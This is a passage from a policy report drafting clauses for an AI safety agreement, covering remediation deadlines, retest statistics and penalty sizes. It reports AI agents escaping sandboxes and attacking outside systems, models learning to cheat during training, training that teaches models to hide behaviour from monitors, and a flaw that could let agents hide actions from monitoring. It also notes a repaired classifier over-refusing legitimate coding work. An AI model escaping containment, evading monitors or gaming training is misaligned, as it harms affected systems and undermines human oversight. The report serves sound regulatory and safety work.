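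Under clause 9, if OpenAI had not screened the Medicare run, the reporting period would have started in early July, and its report would have been due about two months before the email it actually sent. If OpenAI had screened the run properly and missed the breach, its report would have been due 72 hours after somebody suspected the breach. A developer that screens honestly is therefore better off than one that doesn't screen, even when it finds nothing. The screening method would need regular testing. For instance, the evaluator could plant fake break-ins in the logs and count how many the developer catches.

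## How should remediation deadlines and retests work?

Clause 10 protects a developer that reports a failure on time, but does not excuse a missed repair. The agreement must therefore define when a repair is late and who decides whether it works. Nobody had settled either point when Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in June 2026. Fortune reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick justified the partial release of Mythos 5 by citing "significant progress", but a developer cannot plan to meet that standard.

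A repair clause should take each failure through six steps:

1. Classify its severity.
2. Limit the harm.
3. Find the cause.
4. Repair it.
5. Retest the repaired system.
6. Close the failure, or escalate to stronger measures if it is still open.

The remediation deadline should cover the retest as well as the repair. Otherwise a developer could meet it with a repair that does nothing.

### Classifying the failure

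Every later deadline depends on severity, so the developer and the regulator will often disagree about how severe a flaw is. In June Anthropic described the bypasses it had seen as either harmless or "minor findings that provide no Mythos-specific uplift". The Commerce Department thought they justified restricting the model worldwide.

The jailbreak scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could settle some of these disputes. Anthropic has published an early version with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times as serious as the one below. The assessor scores a jailbreak on the four points described earlier, and the total determines its level. The assessor can then raise the level, for instance if no quick repair exists, but cannot lower it.

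A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools always gets CJS-0. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have scored highly in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero now that every scanner detects it. This makes sense because blocking what anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But it lets a developer excuse a broken safeguard by pointing out that a competitor's is broken too. An agreement could prevent that by counting what other models provide only when their safeguards are working.

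The scale covers only jailbreaks used for hacking, so an agreement would need separate criteria for agents that escape and for dangerous test results. It would also need someone neutral to assign the scores. The developer knows the most about the failure but gains from a low score, and an agency that fears blame may score everything as critical. The evaluator is the best choice, with appeals going to the panel in clause 5.

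### Limiting the harm

Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, so the agreement needs a separate, much shorter deadline for limiting the harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) suggests this is feasible. It describes a monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

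That makes one hour a reasonable limit for stopping an agent inside the company. A day is reasonable for shutting down a public model, since Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter.

A developer can often avoid fully withdrawing a model by removing its internet access, restricting it to approved customers or blocking one kind of request. For example, when Fable 5's new classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the user still gets some help. An agreement should list such options, because a developer who must choose between full withdrawal and doing nothing will be tempted to classify the failure as minor.

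The developer must also preserve the evidence. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (a different body from CAISI), tells federal agencies to collect data from a computer's memory within 24 hours and to avoid destroying it while they contain an attack. For an AI failure, the developer should keep the logs and an exact copy of the faulty version. The evaluator will need that copy during the retest to check that the original attack still works on the unrepaired model. If it doesn't, a clean result on the repaired model may only mean that the evaluator is doing the attack wrong.

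### Deadlines in software and aviation

In June 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous software flaws first and defer the rest (CISA (2026)). Agencies must ask four questions about each flaw. Can outsiders reach the system? Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used? Can an attacker automate the whole attack? Would the attacker get total or only partial control? DePinto and Wang, in *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization*, reproduce the deadlines for all 16 possible combinations. The table below shows six of them, with two sharing the last row:

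| Can outsiders reach it? | Known attacks? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Total or partial | Next major upgrade |

An agency that takes an exposed system off the internet can extend its deadline for fixing a flaw from three days to 60, as long as nobody is known to be exploiting the flaw. An AI agreement should copy this rule, because the extra time to repair a model properly gives the developer a good reason to restrict it quickly.

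Short deadlines are credible only if they are rare. CISA found that at one large agency only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's vulnerability catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. Verizon's figures support his doubt. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

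CISA's previous directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines, so there is no record of compliance yet. A notice from FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires companies selling those services to the government to adopt matching rules by the same date. A government can evidently impose repair deadlines on private companies as a condition of buying from them.

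Researchers also set deadlines without any legal power. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, even if users are still at risk (Google Project Zero (2019)). The deadline is only seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. The threat works because publication is automatic and non-negotiable.

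Automatically publishing an unfixed jailbreak would be dangerous, because criminals could copy it the same day. But a newer part of the policy would suit AI. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced within about a week of reporting a flaw which product is affected and when the deadline expires, without technical details (Willis (2025)). The extra 30 days, which give users time to install a fix (Willis (2021)), matter less for AI because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can update it for every customer at once.

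Aviation has the strictest rules of the three. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable order to inspect or repair them. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), an operator that has not complied breaks the law each time it flies the aircraft. According to FAA's *AC 39-10* (2016), the agency can consult the public before issuing a directive or issue an emergency directive, depending on the danger.

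An airworthiness directive still applies to an aircraft even if someone has modified the area it covers. An AI agreement needs the same rule, or a developer could avoid a required repair by releasing an update under a new name. The repair duty should also cover other models built on the same weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are, because a fault in one may also exist in the other.

### How long have AI repairs taken?

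AI developers often do not know what a repair will involve, unlike software makers, who can usually find the faulty lines of code and change them. There are also few public examples of AI repairs to base a deadline on.

| Repair in 2026 | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's freeze on changes to its training environments, from April | About a month | Anthropic re-certified each repaired environment |
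| Fable 5, June | 18 days under export controls | New classifier, tested by CAISI; Commerce lifted the controls |
| OpenAI's pause in training its latest models for release, summer | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training environments, summer | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | New classifier; manual review of the riskiest environments |
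| OpenAI's second pause, September | 11 days | Agents tried to escape, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found |

These figures are only rough guides. The 18 days for Fable 5 include negotiations with the government, and the companies chose when to end the other pauses. The training pauses also covered only part of each company's work. OpenAI's largest planned training run and many tasks involving Astra, its next model, were still on hold on 18 August. Still, the cases suggest that a developer working urgently can make a narrow repair in about two weeks, while rebuilding a training system takes a month or more.

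In the July failure, the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through an unknown software flaw. In August OpenAI described new network controls, designed so that one compromised task could not by itself give a model access to the internet. In September a research model got limited internet access through a configuration error, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had still been introducing the controls in August, so this does not prove that they failed where they were in place. However, an agreement that defined the July failure as the software flaw would have treated it as closed. The agreement should define the failure as unauthorised access to the internet, so that access by a second route counts as the same failure recurring.

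During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found routes out of their closed environments, between internal systems and onto the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. The break-out attempts were a much better test than just confirming that OpenAI had corrected the configuration error, but OpenAI ran the test and judged the result itself.

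Finding the cause is slower still when the model's behaviour is part of the problem. A month after disclosing its own incidents, Anthropic was still investigating why its models had behaved as they did. It suspected that cheating during training was partly to blame, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. This makes the explanation plausible but does not prove that cheating during training caused the real incidents.

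An agreement should require a developer to explain the cause of a failure in full, but it should sometimes let the developer make the repair first. Closing a security hole in a test environment protects the public even if nobody knows why the model used it. The developer could submit the final report on the cause within 60 days of the repair, as in the EU's Code of Practice.

### Who may extend a deadline?

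Some deadline extensions will be reasonable, but a developer should not be able to grant its own. Project Zero and the FAA use different criteria for granting them. In 2020 Project Zero refused extra time for any flaw that would take more than 104 days to fix, so only companies that had nearly finished could get it (Willis (2020)). The FAA lets anyone propose a later date or a different repair, but they may use it only if it provides an acceptable level of safety and the responsible FAA manager approves it.

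The FAA's criterion is better for AI because it is easier to test whether the public is safe in the meantime than to check a developer's claim that it is nearly finished, which an outsider can hardly do. The agency should grant an extension only if the evaluator has tried to break the temporary restrictions and found that they hold. The developer should also show what it has tried, what it has learned about the cause and what it will do next. It can appeal a refusal to the panel, but the restrictions should stay in place until the panel decides.

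Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that slowing down should mean giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety bar rather than imposing a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This applies especially to the most dangerous failures. If a model is already out of use, a repair deadline adds little, because the developer loses money every day and will hurry anyway. A deadline might even push the evaluator to approve a poor repair. Deadlines matter most for less severe failures, where the model stays on sale and the developer could otherwise delay the repair indefinitely.

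Many contracts also allow a cure period before a sanction applies, but a remediation deadline already gives the developer time to fix the problem. Adding a 30-day cure period to a 14-day deadline makes it a 44-day deadline. A cure period of perhaps five working days is reasonable for a late document, but there should be none for a missed repair or for failing to restrict a dangerous model.

### What can a retest prove?

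Suppose an evaluator attacks a repaired safeguard *n* times and never gets through. The true success rate could still be above zero, since the evaluator may have been unlucky. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. After 100 clean attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3%.

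| To show a success rate below | Clean attempts needed | Chance that an attacker gets through in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |

Blocking 99% of attacks is weaker protection than it may seem, because an attacker can try more than once. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's new classifier blocked over 99% of attacks, but did not say how many attempts that figure was based on. It added that in the few remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If a success would be dangerous, though, the required block rate should depend on how many tries an attacker gets before the developer closes the account, and on how easily the attacker can open another one.

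Requiring a perfect score can fail safeguards that meet the standard. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would fail a 299-attempt test about a quarter of the time. If the evaluator instead runs 473 attempts and allows one failure, a pass still gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and this safeguard would pass about 92% of the time.

The parties must agree in advance on a limit to the number of retests. A safeguard with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing any one retest. If the developer could take ten retests without changing the safeguard, its chance of passing at least one would rise to 40%.

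Counting clean test runs is a poor way to check whether a repair has fixed rare misbehaviour by agents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of past runs. If an agent misbehaves once in a million runs, an evaluator would need about three million clean runs to show that a repair had reduced the rate. Recreating the conditions that led to the failure makes more sense. Anthropic has done this since discovering that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. One of its new tests is a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution, used to see whether the model gives up or looks for a way out.

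### Why a clean retest can mislead

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same. Sending one prompt 299 times to a classifier that always gives it the same answer counts as only one attempt. Attackers also study what the safeguard blocked and change their prompts, so a success rate measured with old attacks is a poor guide to how often new ones will succeed.

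In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed for each defence broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The earlier results were probably accurate for the attacks used, but those attacks were a poor guide to what a determined person would do.

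The effort needed to break a safeguard is a more useful measure than whether it can be broken. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. A retest could therefore require a set number of hours of attacks by experts who can see the results of earlier attempts, as well as a minimum number of automated attempts.

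A developer can also spoil a retest by training on it. If engineers add the failed prompts to the training data, the model may learn to refuse those prompts and little else. Training against a monitor may also teach the model to hide the behaviour that the monitor detects. Anthropic modified its new classifier for training environments to avoid rewarding models for evading it. It also found that some earlier runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which it tries to avoid for the same reason. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the developer fixed the model as well as whether it now passes.

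Keeping the retest secret deals with much of this. The evaluator should write new tests for each repair, run them where the developer cannot see the prompts, and keep the exact questions secret afterwards in case it needs them again. The evaluator can still describe what went wrong, which the developer needs to know for the next repair.

The person who judges the retest should also have no part in the repair. Anthropic's automatic monitors correctly flagged some faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. In October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the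 two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Under a binding agreement, those weaknesses would remain open until someone independent of the repair had verified the fixes.

A repair can also cause new faults. Fable 5's new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often, and a classifier that blocked everything would pass any test of resistance to attack. The evaluator should therefore rerun the short automatic tests in Schedule A and measure how often the repaired model refuses legitimate work, including work that protects the public, such as finding and fixing software flaws.

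### Failures that nobody can repair

CISA's directive does not cover flaws that have no patch, as the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Agencies must contact CISA about special cases. This gap would matter much more for AI, because a developer cannot meet a deadline for a repair that nobody knows how to make. Anthropic, for example, thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

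The agreement should not require a repair that the developer cannot make, but it should keep a dangerous model off the market even if its fault is hard to fix. If the deadline passes without a repair, the developer should keep or tighten the restrictions until it finds one, and withdraw the model if the restrictions do not work. Customers could go back to an earlier version without the fault, if there is one. Going back is easier during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of cheating in Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and returned to a copy from three days before, when the model had not yet learned the behaviour.

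Engineers may still need to run a withdrawn model to study it. The FAA can issue a special permit to fly an unrepaired aircraft to a repair facility, sometimes under extra conditions, and can refuse if the flight would be unsafe. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer run a withdrawn model in a closed environment, only for repair work. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it moved safety research to its more secure environments before other work.

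Remediation deadlines and retests don't work once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can stop distributing the weights, withdraw the model from its own services and release a repaired version, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Users can also remove many safeguards by training the model further.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models with safeguards added later. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in a prompt. Because the filtering has to happen before training, it also cannot repair a model that is already public. For open weights, the agreement has to rely on tests before release, including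 an attempt to undo the safeguards by further training. Its repair deadlines can cover only the services that the developer controls.

### An illustrative schedule

These clauses continue the model agreement. The numbers are illustrations based on the few cases above.

> **Clause 11.** The Evaluator shall assign each Failure to a tier in Schedule E within two days of the Developer's report. Until then, the Developer shall apply the limits for the highest tier that the Agency reasonably proposes. The Developer shall preserve the affected model version and its logs.

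> **Clause 12.** A Failure remains open until an Evaluator that took no part in the repair confirms in writing that the repaired system has passed a retest. The Developer shall not see the retest in advance or train on it. If the system fails the retest, the Developer shall change the repair, and the Evaluator shall use new tests for the next retest.

> **Clause 13.** The Agency may extend a repair deadline once, by no more than its original length, if the Developer applies before the deadline and the Evaluator confirms that the limits on use are working. If the Failure is still open when the deadline passes, the Developer shall withdraw the affected function, or the whole model if it cannot separate that function, until the Failure is closed.

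**Schedule E (illustration only)**

| Tier | Example | Limit harm within | Repair and pass retest within | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An agent attacks outside systems, or a jailbreak opens up a wide range of expert-level attacks | One hour inside the company; 24 hours for a public model | No fixed date; the model stays out of use until it passes | Success rate below 0.1%, plus 100 hours of expert attack |
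| High | A narrow jailbreak gives experts a serious new ability | 24 hours | 14 days | Success rate below 1%, plus 40 hours of expert attack |
| Medium | A jailbreak gives novices some help | Seven days | 30 days | Success rate below 1% |
| Low | A jailbreak gives only what weaker models already provide | No limit | 90 days | The Developer's own test, which the Evaluator may check |

If the original failure was by an agent, the evaluator would test a set number of escape attempts under similar conditions instead of using the success rate.

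Under this schedule, the dispute over Fable 5 could have ended much sooner. If the government had proposed the critical tier, Anthropic would have had to take the model offline while the evaluator examined Amazon's report. If the evaluator had agreed with Anthropic that weaker models could do the same, Fable 5 would have returned within about two days, and Anthropic would have had 90 days to improve the classifier. If the evaluator had found a broad bypass, the model would have stayed offline until Anthropic fixed the bypass, possibly for more than 18 days.

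## How large must a penalty be?

Clause 3 of the model agreement requires a payment for each day of early release but leaves the amount to Schedule B. The amount must be large enough that the developer can't treat it as a fee for breaking the agreement, but a court may refuse to enforce it if it is too large.

### The basic condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a developer gains *g* by breaking a promise, and a regulator punishes the breach with probability *p* by imposing a fine *F*. On average the breach earns the developer *g* − *pF*, while keeping the promise earns nothing extra. The breach is therefore unprofitable only if

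*pF* > *g*

which is the same as *F* > *g*/*p*. A regulator that punishes one breach in four needs a fine of more than four times the gain.

This result depends on five assumptions:

1. The developer cares about its average profit and not about risk.
2. It has roughly correct estimates of *g* and *p*.
3. It loses nothing else if the regulator catches it, such as customers.
4. It pays the fine promptly and in full.
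5. The people who decide to break the promise bear the cost of the fine.

None of these is quite true of a real company, and the last two cause the most problems, but the condition gives a useful first estimate.

### A release 30 days early

Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of *T*, and a new model brings in half of it at a profit margin of 50%. Clause 1 makes the developer wait 30 days after it delivers its test results. If it releases the model at once, it gains 30 days of profit:

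*g* = *T* × 1/2 × 1/2 × 30/365 ≈ 2.05% of *T*

The EU AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission. Even if the Commission could prove one of the Act's grounds for a fine and always imposed the maximum, the probability of punishment would have to be at least 2.05/3, or about 68%.

That would be hard for a new regulator to achieve. If it has an 80% chance of discovering the breach and an 80% chance of then proving it, the overall probability of punishment is 64%, and the early release is still profitable. If the Commission set the fine at 2% of turnover, the early release would be profitable even if punishment were certain.

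The gain could easily be smaller or larger than 2.05%. Many customers would have paid for the developer's older model during those 30 days. If four-fifths of the new model's profit would have come in anyway, the gain falls to 0.41% of turnover and the necessary probability to 14%. But a developer that releases before a competitor may win customers who stay for years. A regulator can't measure either effect well, so it should leave a margin for error.

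Delay also weakens a fine. A developer that can earn 20% a year on its money would value a fine due in two years at about 69% of its face value, which raises the necessary probability from 69% to 99%. Growth in turnover can offset this, because the EU cap depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year", which in competition law means the year before the decision. If that reading applies here and turnover has doubled by then, the cap is 6% of the original turnover and the necessary probability halves.

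### The maximum fines

With a turnover of $20 billion, the developer gains about $411 million from the early release, or $13.7 million a day. The table compares this gain with the largest fines existing laws allow, counting the release as one violation.

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for this developer | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | 69% |
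| EU Digital Services Act | 6% of turnover | $1.2 billion | 34% |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | $1.4 billion | 29% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | No probability is enough |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million | No probability is enough |
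| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | The same as New York | $1 million | No probability is enough |

The Digital Services Act and the rules on banned practices show that EU legislators will set maximum penalties well above 3%, though neither would normally cover an early release. The 7% maximum now applies, for instance, to companies that sell apps for making fake nude images of real people, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

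The state figures come from the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the law the Illinois governor signed in July kept the caps. For the developer in the example, $1 million is less than two hours of profit from the model.

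Earlier drafts set higher maximum penalties. California's legislators cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's legislators cut theirs from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original $10 million would have been less than one day's profit.

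SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a better design because its maximum penalties rose with the cost of the computing power used to train a model. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation, which is still too small here.

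### Counting violations

The maximum penalty under a "per violation" cap depends on what counts as one violation. A prosecutor might count the whole release once, each day separately, or each day for each model. The table assumes that the early release involves up to three models, which together bring in half the developer's revenue.

| Method of counting | Violations | SB 53 maximum | RAISE or SB 315 maximum |
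|---|---|---|---|
| The release as a whole | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each day | 30 | $30 million | $88 million |
| Each day for each of three models | 90 | $90 million | $268 million |

No single state could impose a penalty large enough to cancel the $411 million gain from the breach, even on the most aggressive count. If all three states counted that way, their combined maximum penalty of $626 million would deter the breach, as long as the probability of punishment was at least 66%.

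SB 53 has no rule for counting violations by day or by model, so a court would have to decide how to count them. The Illinois law gives developers a good argument against daily counting. It sets a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement, a form identifying the company and its owners. This suggests that the legislators would have written a daily penalty for the serious violations if they had wanted one. New York has the same $1,000 daily penalty, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). A developer could also argue that a "subsequent" violation means one committed after a court has already penalised the first.

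A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would explicitly penalize each day of a violation, by up to $250,000 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Over 30 days, one violation would bring at most $7.5 million, so prosecutors would need to find 55 separate violations on each day to match the gain. As of November, Congress had not passed this bill or any other proposal for mandatory frontier safety duties, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

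A low cap per violation can still produce a large penalty if courts count many violations. California's unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In the state's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted about 275,000 violations of this law and the false advertising law, at $1,250 each. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million of the total.

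That may help explain which laws Attorney General Rob Bonta used when he sued OpenAI in November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

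Taking away profits targets *g* directly, so legislators don't have to guess how large a fixed cap should be. But a developer that loses the gain only half the time still comes out ahead, so the court has to add a penalty.

Some breaches are also much easier to hide than others. Anyone can see a public release, so the main uncertainty is whether the regulator can prove a breach, but a developer could quietly stop reviewing its agents' logs. OpenAI's review of old runs cost more than $500,000 a day, so skipping 90 days of similar work would save about $45 million. If the chance of discovery were 10%, the fine would have to exceed $450 million. The largest penalties should therefore be for concealment and false statements, which also leaves room for lighter penalties when a developer reports a breach promptly.

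### Do fines change what companies do?

Most of the evidence comes from workplace safety and pollution, where regulators deal with thousands of sites and can compare them. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces randomly chosen for safety inspections with 409 matched workplaces that had been eligible but were not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. Random selection makes this strong evidence that enforcement works, but the study can't separate the effect of a fine from that of the visit.

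Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff (2005) studied penalties more directly, using records of US factories before and after federal safety inspections. Inspections that led to a penalty reduced injuries by about 19% between 1979 and 1985, by 11% between 1987 and 1991, and by a statistically insignificant 1% between 1992 and 1998. The penalties weren't random, so other differences between the factories may explain part of the pattern. Still, the decline suggests that a fine that once reduced injuries may not keep doing so.

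Fines can also influence companies that did not pay them. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution by US pulp and paper mills. In the year after one additional fine, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious and raised their estimate of *p* in the basic condition. Milder responses without a fine had no detectable effect. States that imposed fines may also have been getting stricter in other ways, which could explain part of the drop. Frontier developers are few and watch each other closely, so a fine against one could quickly raise the others' estimates too.

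Publicity seems to have a similar effect. From 2009, the US workplace safety agency issued press releases about fines above a certain amount. Matthew Johnson (2020) compared cases just above and just below the cut-off, which should otherwise have been much alike. One press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

A small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) ran an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents a small sum for collecting their children late. Late pick-ups at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently came to see the fine as the price of a service. The experiment studied parents rather than companies, but the executives of a developer facing a maximum fine of $1 million might reason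 the same way.

Assumption 3, that the company loses nothing else, is reasonable for some breaches but not others. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) estimated that US companies caught misstating their accounts lost 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations as from all their legal penalties. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that companies that committed environmental violations lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so the damage to their reputations cost them almost nothing. This is probably because misstated accounts deceive a company's own investors, while pollution harms people who do no business with the company. An agent that breaks into someone else's computers looks more like pollution, so a regulator should not count on customers to punish the developer.

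A review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues (2016) covered 58 studies of corporate offending. Most single measures, including punishment alone, had weak or uncertain effects, while combinations of measures reduced offending more consistently. Hardly any of this research concerns one very profitable decision by a very large company, so a regulator can't use it to decide how large an AI penalty should be. The findings do suggest that a fine works better alongside inspections and publicity.

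### When the possible harm exceeds the company's assets

A company can't pay more than it has, however large a fine the law sets. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose an accident would cause harm *h*, and a precaution costing *c* would reduce the probability of the accident by *d*. The precaution is worth taking if *dh* > *c*. But a company whose assets *A* are smaller than *h* can lose at most *A*. If it thinks only of its own money, it takes the precaution only if *dA* > *c*.

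For example, an accident might do $1 trillion of damage, while the developer has assets of $100 billion. A precaution that reduces the probability of the accident by 0.1 percentage points saves the public $1 billion on average but saves the developer only $100 million. If the precaution costs $300 million, the developer will refuse to pay for it. Threatening it with damages of $10 trillion would not change its decision, because it cannot lose more than its assets. The developer may also be able to pay much less than its market value suggests, because its shares would collapse on the day of the accident.

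Regulators can avoid this problem by penalising the missing precaution instead of the harm. If skipping the precaution saves $300 million and the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out, a fine above $600 million removes the incentive to skip it, and the developer can pay that fine. This is one of the better arguments for a safety agreement, because duties to test, report and repair apply before an accident, when a fine the company can afford may still be large enough to deter it.

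### Other sanctions

A daily penalty gives a developer a reason to stop at any point, since each further day adds to the total. It works best once the regulator has noticed the breach, because *p* is then close to one for each remaining day. The rate still has to be high. The Digital Services Act allows periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which would be $2.7 million a day for the developer in the example, a fifth of what it earns from the early release. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments only when explaining how to set amounts, and it gives no daily rate.

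If the developer deposits the money with a neutral trustee in advance (an arrangement called escrow), the regulator does not have to collect it years later. This avoids most of the delay and protects against the risk that the company cannot pay. US coal-mining companies must similarly post a bond before they dig, in case they abandon the land without restoring it. A large deposit is expensive, but the agreement could allow a bank guarantee instead. Escrow does not solve Shavell's problem for the largest accidents, because a company can't deposit more than it owns.

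Insurance can pay for more damage than a company's own assets could cover, and an insurer has its own reasons to inspect. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks over 14 years. When one US state closed its public fund for clean-up costs and tank owners had to buy private insurance, costly leaks became more than 20% less common. The insurers charged more for risky tanks, which gave owners a reason to replace them. But those insurers had data on thousands of leaks, and there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so prices for AI developers would be guesses. A developer with full cover at a price that didn't vary with risk would have less reason to be careful.

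Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a catastrophe. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that US law caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it, which makes payment quicker but does not reduce the possible damage. After a large accident, every reactor operator has to contribute, including those that were not involved. This feature is worth copying, because if frontier developers shared liability in this way, each would have a financial interest in its competitors' safety.

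A stop order takes away the gain itself, whatever the company's assets. It is also easier to calculate than a fine, because nobody has to estimate the developer's turnover or margin. If daily profit is constant, a suspension of more than *e*/*p* days deters a developer from releasing a model *e* days early, where *p* is the probability of punishment. With a 50% chance of punishment, a release 30 days early calls for a suspension of more than 60 days. Suspension also takes away a developer's lead over competitors, which it may care about more than money.

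The European Commission can use this sanction under Article 93 of the AI Act, but the penalty sections of the three state laws allow only monetary penalties.

The drawback of a stop order is the harm it does if the regulator is wrong. Suspending the model in the example would cost the developer $13.7 million a day and leave customers without a service they may depend on. The panel in clause 5 should therefore review any suspension within days.

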